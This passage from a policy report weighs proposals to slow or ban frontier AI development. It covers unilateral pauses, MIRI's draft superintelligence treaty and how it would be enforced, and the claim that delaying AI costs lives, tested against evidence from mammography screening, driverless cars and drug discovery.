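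METR's November review is some evidence against this, since METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold. But the review appeared three weeks after the team moved in, and the kind of capture Karpf describes would take years. His remedy is government enforcement, including a Federal Trade Commission that holds companies liable for the harm their products cause. Amodei's proposed law would meet part of the objection by making evaluators compulsory, but it would not settle who chooses or pays them.

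Amodei believes that a leading company can improve its rivals by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic hires someone drawn by one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The accord came about two weeks after his essay and is consistent with this account, though the White House arranged it and its promises are weaker than Anthropic's. Amodei concedes that a company that stays ahead to lead by example also speeds up the whole field.

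### Competition law

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to release better products more slowly can look like a cartel. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court held that a trade group couldn't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

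Companies have more freedom to share safety research or agree on how to test models, because neither directly limits what they sell. An agreement to cap the speed of development is legally much riskier. This is why Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". An exemption could outlast the danger that justified it, or help a few large companies divide the market. Congress could avoid both problems by setting the limits itself, because companies can each obey a law without making an agreement that needs an exemption. Passing a law would take longer, but in the meantime a company can legally slow down alone.

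### Should a careful company stop alone?

The blogger Scott Alexander set off a dispute about this in autumn 2026 with a post called *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". By his definition, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, people who hold this view believe that companies worried about alignment must stop even if they expect others to keep racing, that their worried employees should quit, and that worried countries should restrict AI on their own.

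Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously. He disagrees with SURA about what to do if both fail. In his "plan C", those companies build powerful AI with as large a lead as they can get, use the lead to make it safe, and release it just before a less careful rival catches up.

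By Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks a global pause is the best outcome but unlikely, so a large share of humanity's chances depends on plan C going well. If the careful companies stop alone, they give up those chances and make a global pause somewhat more likely, or possibly no more likely. Decker (2026) takes the same side in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. He argues, as Bostrom did, that a company needs a lead to take precautions, so if the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

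Mowshowitz concedes that the low odds of a global pause are Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He also thinks stopping and plan C conflict less than Alexander suggests, because a researcher who resigns in protest can make both the public and the remaining companies take the danger more seriously. He tentatively expects moderate versions of SURA to help even plan C, but accepts that extreme versions could damage it.

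Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, attacks plan C itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), comparing it to openly nationalist calls for American dominance in AI. He writes that the tone is very different, but that in both, people who consider themselves the good guys are supposed to accelerate so that they have power before the bad guys do. This is a serious problem for plan C, because any developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can use the same reasoning. Altman and Musk used similar reasoning when they founded OpenAI to compete with Google.

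The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks AI companies have options besides stopping for good and racing on. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company stop its capability research, invite others to do the same, and resume if they don't. The company would move its capability researchers to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. It could define the pause to fit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors.

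The assurance game from the start of this report gives a rough idea of when such a pause is worth trying. Suppose both companies are racing and each gets 2 points a round. One pauses for a single round and gets 1 point instead of 2. If the rival then joins, both get 4 points in every later round, and if it doesn't, both go back to racing for 2. With five rounds left after the pause, the company gives up 1 point for a chance of gaining 10, so pausing is worthwhile if the rival is more than 10 percent likely to follow.

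That assumes the company can recover the ground it lost. If it also loses 1 point in each of the five later rounds after an unanswered pause, the rival has to be more than 40 percent likely to follow. Leading companies release new models about a week apart, so a pause of several months might well do lasting commercial damage, while a pause of a few weeks might do very little. Decker's argument is therefore strongest against a long pause that a company refuses to end, and Irving does not propose that.

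Alexander's preferred alternative, in which companies promise to stop if others do, avoids the disadvantage of stopping first, but Irving doubts that it is easier to arrange. To honour such a promise, a company has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have stopped, and companies don't usually act on evidence like that. Embedded evaluators could improve the evidence. METR could confirm from inside Anthropic that a pause was real, but OpenAI and Google would have to let evaluators in too for Anthropic to know whether they had joined it.

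## A proposed treaty to ban superintelligence, and whether bans work

Amodei's claim that stopping AI is infeasible is easiest to test against a specific plan. The most detailed one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The book's website includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which MIRI offers only as an illustration, noting that its writers aren't policymakers. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a version with fifteen articles and a long commentary.

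A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published a milder proposal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It is a one-sentence call to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus on safety. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and people as politically opposed as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

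The statement calls for a ban only on superintelligence and doesn't say how the ban would work. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, so a government enforcing the ban would have to stop developers at some earlier point. MIRI's proposed treaty would stop them long before they could build superintelligence.

### Limits on training, chips and research

The treaty measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

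- Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations is illegal.
- Training an existing model further is illegal above 10²³ operations.
- Any training above 10²² operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that it uses only techniques on an approved list.

The treaty would forbid training a new model with even a tenth of the computing used to train GPT-4, which took more than 10²⁵ operations. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would allow exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

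To enforce these limits, governments would control the chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a registered facility under constant monitoring. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory on. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points out that production depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC manufactures them, and only ASML makes TSMC's most advanced machines.

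The treaty also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, including research on better AI chips and on methods for training a model across many small sites. Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading companies have only about 5,000 researchers, a few hundred of whom are critical.

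### Enforcement and ending

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would carry out inspections and adjust the limits as AI changes. Other countries could join the treaty, and perhaps later the council.

If a country or company appeared to be working towards superintelligence, treaty members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They would have to explain the attack publicly and stop once the threat was over, and other members would agree not to retaliate.

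A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face attack if it later tried to build superintelligence.

The treaty has no end date. In the commentary, Scher and his co-authors suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years and experts agree that their methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to build the technology. They think this might take decades. The treaty itself does not include these conditions and only requires a review conference every three years. Changing its main provisions would need the consent of both the United States and China.

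The proposers don't expect governments to sign anything like this soon. They propose to start with modest steps, such as a communication channel between Washington and Beijing, then add advance notice of large training runs, and only later set binding limits. The September 2026 summit produced the channel but no known commitment to announce training runs.

### Better algorithms

A fixed limit on computing power becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the reporting threshold. In about two and a half years, one H100 chip could do the work that now takes 16.

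This is why the treaty restricts research as well as chips. The alternative, lowering the chip limits every year, would eventually mean monitoring home computers, which Scher and his co-authors oppose and doubt is possible. The chip limits would also help slow the development of better algorithms, because researchers usually need a lot of computing power to test whether a new method works at scale. But a few people with ordinary hardware might still discover a different approach, and Scher and his co-authors admit that inspectors could easily miss a group that small.

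Advances in AI have made this problem harder since the treaty was proposed. The 2025 proposal said that running existing models probably couldn't contribute much to building superintelligence. It warned that once AI could automate a substantial part of AI research, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive inspection. METR's recent review of Anthropic suggests that AI may already have nearly doubled the speed of the company's research. A treaty that lets everyone keep using today's models might therefore let them keep improving AI, yet MIRI described the same limits on training in May 2026.

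### Hidden data centres

How easily a country could cheat depends on how many chips it would have to hide. The table uses estimates by Scher and colleagues, who assume the chips run at half their maximum speed.

| H100 chips or equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How hard the site is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
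| 100 | 4 months | Probably difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |

The biggest data centres need special power lines and give off heat that satellites can detect. A country could disguise one as an aluminium smelter, which uses a similar amount of electricity, but inspectors could visit every smelter. They could also compare chip sales records with declared chips and interview the people who build data centres. The treaty offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

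A hidden site with 1,000 chips is a more serious problem, because it could break the training limit in under two weeks. Smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so the chips for such a site exist. But 1,000 chips would need about four months to reach 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4, and more than three years to reach 10²⁶. Unless algorithms improve a lot, a small secret project would find it very hard to overtake what the leading companies have already built.

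The treaty would let the United States or China block a short-notice inspection of a suspected secret site on its own territory. Registered facilities have to accept constant monitoring, but visits to suspected sites need approval from the Executive Council, which decides by consensus. The chemical weapons treaty of 1993, a model for the AI treaty, allows an inspection to go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Under the AI treaty, each superpower would have to rely on its own spies and satellites to detect secret sites in the other.

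Adopting the chemical treaty's rule could fix this, although two rivals might refuse to sign without a veto. Small clusters would be harder to deal with. The proposed treaty gives governments 120 days to register every cluster it covers, but its drafters' timetable allows two years to find the smallest.

### Countries that refuse to join

Scher and his co-authors accept that a ban has to be global. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, somebody else would reach the same point within a couple of years.

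The proposed treaty would make joining attractive and staying out difficult. Members could buy AI chips and run large data centres under supervision, while other countries would normally get neither chips nor the equipment to make them. Most countries can't produce advanced chips themselves, so this would be a serious obstacle. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of these chips, is not a UN member, but it already accepts nuclear inspections under a special arrangement, and the proposal includes a similar one for AI.

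Such pressure has partly worked for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members and probably kept many countries from building the bomb. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea left the treaty and tested one. Scher and colleagues think a single failure with superintelligence could be as bad as a nuclear war, so by their own standard that record isn't good enough. AI controls might work better for a while because the chip supply is so concentrated, but they would work least well against China, which is developing its own chip industry.

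The hardest part of a ban is getting the United States and China to agree to it. Neither government wants a ban at present, but if both did, they could probably stop nearly everyone else from building a frontier model for several years.

### Models already published

No treaty can recall a model that people have downloaded. Scher and his co-authors therefore let people keep using published models but limit how much further anyone can train them. The limit is 10²³ operations. A group could exceed it by training for more than about 73 days on 16 H100s, a cluster too small to be monitored.

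The treaty's success thus depends partly on what is already public when it takes effect. In late 2025, the authors could assume that open models were well short of dangerous. A year later, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well at hacking as a leading closed model from June. A ban signed today would not take such models away from criminals, and those models might also help people do prohibited research. The ban could only stop the next, stronger model from appearing. Each strong open release before a ban worsens this problem, which is an argument for restricting open weights early, even if a wider ban comes later.

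### War and concentrated power

The authors' examples of using force to stop dangerous technology include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese strike on an American one, could start a nuclear war, and neither government could trust the other's promise not to retaliate.

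Supporters reply that a race could lead to the same war. Abecassis, who helped write the treaty, sees the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. Scher and colleagues argue that governments will consider using force whatever a treaty allows, so it is better to agree in advance on when force is justified and when it must stop.

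Clear rules could prevent some misunderstandings, but this treaty requires less approval to attack a suspected secret site than to inspect it. The United States and China must both approve a visit, while any member may attack if it has "credible evidence" and believes force is necessary, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. The treaty also assumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a government could treat an ordinary commercial violation as a threat to its survival. Requiring an inspection before any attack, except in an emergency, would make the treaty less dangerous. The threat of force may still not be believable against a nuclear power, as Acheson said of the Baruch Plan's penalties.

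A ban could also concentrate power. Two governments would decide who may own large numbers of chips and which ideas researchers may publish. Some opponents fear that institutions strong enough to enforce a worldwide halt could become a permanent tyranny. Scher and his co-authors reply that racing is more dangerous, because if a company managed to control a superintelligence, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history.

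That reply is persuasive about the worst case, but a treaty could still help existing authoritarian governments. Officials who know where every AI researcher works could use the information against dissidents. The treaty tries to limit what inspectors may take away and pass on, but those rules do little to stop a government misusing information about its own citizens. The danger grows as the controls last longer and spread further beyond large data centres.

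### Two earlier bans

In July 1974, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about inserting genes from viruses that cause tumours in animals. Laboratories around the world complied. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the moratorium with safety guidelines. Most experiments could resume with suitable precautions, but the most dangerous stayed off limits. The feared accidents didn't happen, and governments later relaxed the rules.

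The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after Asilomar. It bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the treaty in 1972 and then expanded its secret weapons programme, partly to exploit the new genetics, until tens of thousands of people worked on it. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had strong suspicions but little proof until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

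One ban held and the other didn't mainly because people had different amounts to gain by cheating. Visibility alone doesn't explain the difference, since both bans covered work that was easy to hide in ordinary laboratories. Biologists who cheated in 1974 would have gained a few months' head start on an experiment they might have struggled to publish. The biotechnology industry barely existed, and a meeting to reconsider the moratorium was already planned. The Soviet military expected a lasting advantage, could work in secret for years, and suspected that the Americans were cheating too.

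AI companies have far more to gain than Berg's colleagues did. Scher and colleagues mention Asilomar as evidence that scientists may agree to restrict their own research. It is good evidence of that, but it is little evidence of whether companies with billions of dollars at stake would do so for decades. Asilomar would be a closer parallel to a short pause on a few dangerous kinds of training, with a date already set for deciding what comes next.

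The biological weapons treaty is a better guide to how governments would behave, but frontier AI is easier to inspect than germ warfare. A secret weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant, whereas a data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to mistake for anything else. The chemical weapons treaty, which does have inspectors, suggests that inspection helps. Member countries have declared 97 production plants, and inspectors have confirmed that most were destroyed, although Syria hid part of its programme.

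A ban on very large training runs therefore looks enforceable if governments want it, but a ban on AI research would have many of the weaknesses of the biological treaty. As algorithms improve and a dangerous model needs fewer chips, a ban on training runs will take on more of those weaknesses too. Prohibition would still be possible, but less reliable, and starting later would make it harder.

### Could a halt become permanent?

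Even people who think a halt could work may worry that it would never end. The blogger wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI advances through steady improvement in computer chips, often called Moore's law, and rapidly growing investment. Investment depends on momentum, so a pause would frighten investors and probably start an "AI winter", a period in which funding collapses. Restarting would then be difficult, because only the slow improvement of chips would still drive progress. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

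Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, she writes, "you're probably not going to forget about it!" She compares people who worry about a permanent halt to a burning person who refuses to let anyone put out the fire in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks these people assume that future generations will be much less able to make decisions than we are.

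The argument about investment supports a slow restart better than a permanent halt. Funding for AI also collapsed in the 1970s and late 1980s, and it came back. If chips kept improving during a pause, building the same system would cost less each year. Companies could also keep selling their existing models. Anthropic alone earns tens of billions of dollars a year, so the industry would have the means and the motive to campaign to end the ban.

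But MIRI's treaty would weaken some of these forces. It restricts research on better chips and algorithms, so the slow progress that wolajacy expects to continue during a pause might largely stop too. No one could teach prohibited research, and after twenty years many of the people who knew how to build frontier models would have retired. Either the United States or China could also block a decision to lift the ban. A government that was behind, or that found the controls useful for watching its own citizens, might never agree that superintelligence was safe enough.

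Other bans show that a restriction can last when few powerful groups want to end it. Many countries have banned human cloning for decades, and there is little commercial or military pressure to allow it. The pressure to build superintelligence would be far greater, both commercially and militarily. Governments would probably be tempted to leave an AI ban too early, especially if they suspected a rival of cheating. Scher and his co-authors share this worry, and expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

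Grace is probably right that a permanent halt is unlikely, but the treaty could make it less likely still by expiring after, say, ten years unless both the United States and China renewed it. Either country could then end the ban by refusing to renew, even if the danger remained. How much a long halt matters also depends on whose interests count. Future generations might lose little if superintelligence arrived fifty years later, but most adults alive today would not live to benefit from it, and Bostrom's 2026 calculation of how long to wait is based on their interests.

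## The claim that slowing AI costs lives, tested on medicine and driving

A long halt to AI development could deprive people alive today of medical treatments and safer transport. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this objection in his October 2023 essay "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that stopping people from building an AI that would have prevented deaths is "a form of murder", 404 Media reported. According to TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto*, he had in mind deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, who rejects the argument, says that people who want faster AI development speak of an "invisible graveyard" of those who die because of delay.

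The argument needs three premises:

1. AI saves many lives, or soon will.
2. Slowing AI development would prevent it from saving them.
3. Preventing a rescue is as bad as killing.

### Breast screening

Some of the best evidence that AI improves medical care comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a trial called MASAI, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to one that used AI to choose whether one or two radiologists read each image and to help them look for cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) compared how many cancers each method missed.

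The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years after the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a 12 percent reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial therefore met its goal of ruling out a rate more than 20 percent higher with AI, but it didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of all cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, with no more false alarms and less work for radiologists.

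The trial didn't measure deaths. Interval cancers are a reasonable stand-in for them because they tend to grow faster than cancers found by screening. The number of cancers found is a weaker measure, since some would never have been fatal. Survival rates can mislead too. The Argument points out that nearly all patients with localised breast cancer survive for five years, compared with about a third once it has spread, and suggests that catching cancers early would bring us much closer to a cure. But if a woman will die at 70 regardless of treatment, finding her cancer at 64 instead of 67 makes her a five-year survivor without lengthening her life.

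*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a second Swedish trial, which found a larger effect. Researchers used AI to pick out 1,315 women who had clear mammograms but a high risk of cancer. Some then had an MRI scan and the rest did not. Over 27 months, 4.8 per 1,000 women in the MRI group had either an interval cancer, a large invasive tumour or cancer in the lymph nodes, compared with 26.1 per 1,000 in the other group. Scanning about 47 women therefore avoided one such case.

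This trial tested MRI, not AI, because AI software had selected the women in both groups. In an earlier trial that selected women by breast density, MRI prevented 4.1 interval cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 19.4 here. The difference suggests that AI is better than breast density at finding women who would benefit from MRI, though the trials differed in other ways.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which reviews research up to 2025, reports that no trial yet has results on deaths. England announced a much larger trial in November 2026, with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

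### Driverless cars

The evidence on driverless cars comes from comparing crash rates, not from randomised trials. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American nonprofit, published an independent study of Waymo's driverless taxis. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the taxis had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

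The study covered July 2021 to December 2024, when Waymo's cars drove 50 million miles without a driver and people drove 222 billion miles in the same places. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute's president said the cars were safer "on a limited scale" and criticised the federal crash-data collection system.

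Waymo's own figures are more recent. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles in five cities. They had 82 percent fewer injury crashes, and 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, than human drivers would have had.

Those figures combine serious injuries with deaths. American drivers kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would kill only about three people over the distance Waymo has covered, which is too few to show how much its cars reduce deaths. Serious injuries are a good stand-in for deaths because many of the same factors cause both. But as Quartz (2026) notes, the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, while many fatal crashes happen on fast rural roads.

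The total benefit is still small because there are few driverless cars. Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week and estimates that it prevents one serious-injury crash every eight days. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, and Waymo accounts for less than a hundredth of one percent of those miles.

### AI-designed drugs

New drugs might save far more lives, but there is less evidence that AI has helped patients this way. Faster, Please!'s *Must AI cure cancer?* points out that for decades the cost of developing a medicine has doubled about every nine years. AI could help reverse this trend by screening billions of molecules and finding promising ones sooner.

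Some tools already save laboratory work. Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development* discusses BindCraft, which designs proteins that attach to a chosen target. Researchers previously generated hundreds of thousands of random candidates and used AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, to see which might fit. BindCraft greatly reduces that work, but a protein that attaches to its target may still fail as a drug.

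*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted how many AI-discovered molecules had passed each stage of testing. In phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase 2, which begins to test whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the industry average. The samples are small, but the results suggest that AI has been better at designing molecules people can tolerate than at finding ones that treat a disease.

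One of the most promising results is for rentosertib, a drug that Insilico Medicine developed with AI to treat an often fatal scarring of the lungs. In a trial published in 2025, doctors in China gave 71 patients one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after the trial than before it, while those on the placebo lost an average of 20 millilitres. Only 18 patients received that dose, and the trial mainly tested safety. Lung capacity is again a stand-in for survival, since 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug extends lives.

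### What a pause would stop

Most of this evidence comes from specialised systems that don't need a stronger frontier model. During a pause, hospitals could keep using software that reads mammograms, and Waymo could keep expanding. Scientists could also keep using the predicted protein structures that DeepMind has already released. *Introductory Notes* (2026) reports that there are more than 200 million of these structures and that over 3.3 million scientists have used them.

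The main proposals for slowing AI, even MIRI's treaty, would also allow such work. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was "seriously calling for a deceleration of AI in science and medicine". 404 Media likewise accused Andreessen of attacking a straw man.

That reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because scientists increasingly use general-purpose models for research. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that these models already speed up AI research considerably. In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, the computer scientist Emma Pierson writes that her doctoral students used to write code to analyse medical data, but now they explain what they want in plain English and AI does the rest. One student recently came to her "giddy with excitement" over a medical discovery made with AI's help.

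General-purpose models may also help doctors directly. In April 2026, researchers mainly from Harvard and Stanford announced that ChatGPT had beaten hundreds of physicians at diagnosing written cases and real patients from their records. The Atlantic's *AI Is Taking Over Hospitals* reports that Adam Rodman, a lead author of the study, felt "a little bit queasy" about how people might use the results. The study tested diagnosis, and a correct diagnosis from ChatGPT saves a life only if the patient's doctor would have missed it and a treatment exists.

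The effect of a pause therefore depends on the use:

| Use of AI | What it relies on | Effect of pausing stronger frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Software trained to read mammograms | Little or none |
| Driverless taxis | Waymo's own driving system | Probably little |
| Protein research | AlphaFold and specialised design tools | Little, unless researchers need frontier models to improve the tools |
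| Diagnosis | General-purpose models | Doctors keep today's models but wait for better ones |
| Planning and analysing research | General-purpose models | Research continues, but speeds up less |

Even where research depends on frontier models, a year's pause may delay a treatment by less than a year. Suppose a new medicine needs four years of laboratory work at today's speed, then eight years of trials and approval, and that a better model would double the speed of the laboratory work but not of the trials. With the better model from the start, the laboratory work takes two years. If the model arrives a year late, researchers do one year's work in the first year and the remaining three years' work in a year and a half, finishing after two and a half years. The pause therefore delays this medicine by six months, and it would not delay a medicine already in trials.

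A more capable AI could help more than this if it also chose better drug candidates, because most fail in trials. It might also shorten the trials, for example by identifying the patients most likely to respond. The second premise is therefore partly true. But Andreessen's claim that *any* slowdown costs lives is too strong, because a slowdown could affect only models with no medical use.

### A year's delay in numbers

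About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a technology would prevent 1 percent of those deaths, delaying it by one year would result in about 620,000 more deaths, or 1,700 for each day of delay. More generally, the expected number of additional deaths is 62 million multiplied by the share of deaths the technology would prevent if it worked, the chance that it would work, and the years of delay.

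The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Lives lost |
|---|---|
| Prevents 1% of deaths, arrives one year late, certain to work | 620,000 |
| Prevents 0.1% of deaths | 62,000 |
| Prevents 10% of deaths | 6.2 million |
| Arrives six months late | 310,000 |
| Arrives ten years late | 6.2 million |
| Has a 20% chance of working | 124,000 |

Together, the low assumptions (0.1 percent, six months and a 20 percent chance) give an estimate of 6,200 lives lost. The high ones (10 percent, ten years and certainty) give 62 million, 10,000 times as many. Nobody knows the inputs well enough to draw much of a conclusion from the result.

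One percent, or 620,000 deaths a year, is a lot for any single technology to prevent. Breast cancer kills about 0.7 million women a year, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, so better screening would have to prevent almost nine in ten of those deaths. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, so driverless cars would have to prevent about half of those deaths, mostly in poorer countries where the cars don't yet operate.

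A broad advance in medicine, however, could prevent far more than 1 percent of deaths. In a 2024 essay, Amodei predicted that AI might compress a century of scientific progress into a decade and perhaps cut cancer deaths by 95 percent. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, so each year of delay would lead to around 9.5 million deaths that the advance would have prevented, about 15 percent of all deaths. Anyone who expects that much from AI should take the deaths from delay very seriously. Amodei does, though he now wants to slow down.

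Slow adoption doesn't necessarily reduce the loss. Suppose a technology prevents 0.2 percent of deaths in its first year, 0.4 percent in its second, and so on until it reaches 1 percent in its fifth. If everything happens a year later, the share of deaths prevented is 0.2 percentage points lower in each of the first five years. The total loss is still 1 percent of a year's deaths, or 620,000 lives, spread over five years. It is smaller only if the rollout catches up, for instance because hospitals use the extra year to prepare.

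Counting lives also ignores how long each death would have been postponed. If each of the 620,000 people would have gained 20 years, the delay means the loss of 12.4 million years of life, compared with 620,000 if each would have gained one year. The calculation also leaves out any deaths that a slower pace would prevent, including those from extinction, a risk that Bostrom's 2026 calculation of how long to wait takes into account.

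### Blocking a rescue

Even if a pause would lead to 620,000 deaths, whether it would be murder depends partly on whether doing harm is morally worse than allowing it, which philosophers have debated for decades. James Rachels argued in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975) that the difference has no moral importance in itself. He imagined one man who drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance, and another who plans to do the same but finds the child already drowning and watches. Rachels thought the two men equally bad.

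Andreessen could use this argument, but it implies more than he wants. If letting someone die is as bad as killing them, anyone who could fund medical research but buys something else is also a killer. That would include investors who put money into social media instead of cancer drugs.

Most people think killing is worse than failing to help, but blocking a rescue is harder to classify. Someone who holds back a swimmer trying to reach a drowning child seems much worse than a bystander who won't swim, even though neither pushed the child in. Matthew Hanser argued in *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People from Being Saved* (1999) that such acts form a separate category.

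Jeff McMahan compared two cases in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993). In both, a person jumps from a burning building and a firefighter puts a net underneath. McMahan thinks that an enemy who pulls the net away kills the jumper, but that a firefighter who moves the net to catch two other people only lets the jumper die. On his view, the difference depends on who provided the help and whether it was already working without them.

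A company that stops its own AI research is withholding help it might have provided, so "murder" is a poor description even if people die as a result. A government that bans everyone from doing the research is more like the person holding back the swimmer. Andreessen is right that a ban needs a stronger justification than declining to help.

But the swimmer endangers nobody, while supporters of a halt think that AI developers endanger everyone. Philippa Foot's *Killing and Letting Die* (1984) has a closer example. A driver is hurrying to save five people from the rising tide, but can reach them only by running over someone trapped on the narrow road. Foot thought the driver must not go on. If she is right, a police officer who stops the car doesn't murder the five.

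The comparison with AI isn't exact, because Foot's driver would certainly kill someone, whereas an AI developer creates a risk of uncertain size, and the people it endangers include the patients it might save. A large risk might justify blocking a large and likely rescue, though a tiny one wouldn't. Drug regulators face a similar choice when they require trials that delay a useful medicine. Some patients die waiting, and critics can reasonably say that a particular trial is too long, but few people would call the regulator a murderer.

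### Pierson's reasons for waiting

Pierson wants AI development to slow down, even though she has a personal interest in faster medical progress. She carries a mutation that gives her a high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers, and her mother, who also has it, developed breast cancer at 45. In her June 2026 essay, she writes that surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier, when she was 35. Amodei was her mentor before he co-founded Anthropic, and they both hoped to use AI to detect cancer.

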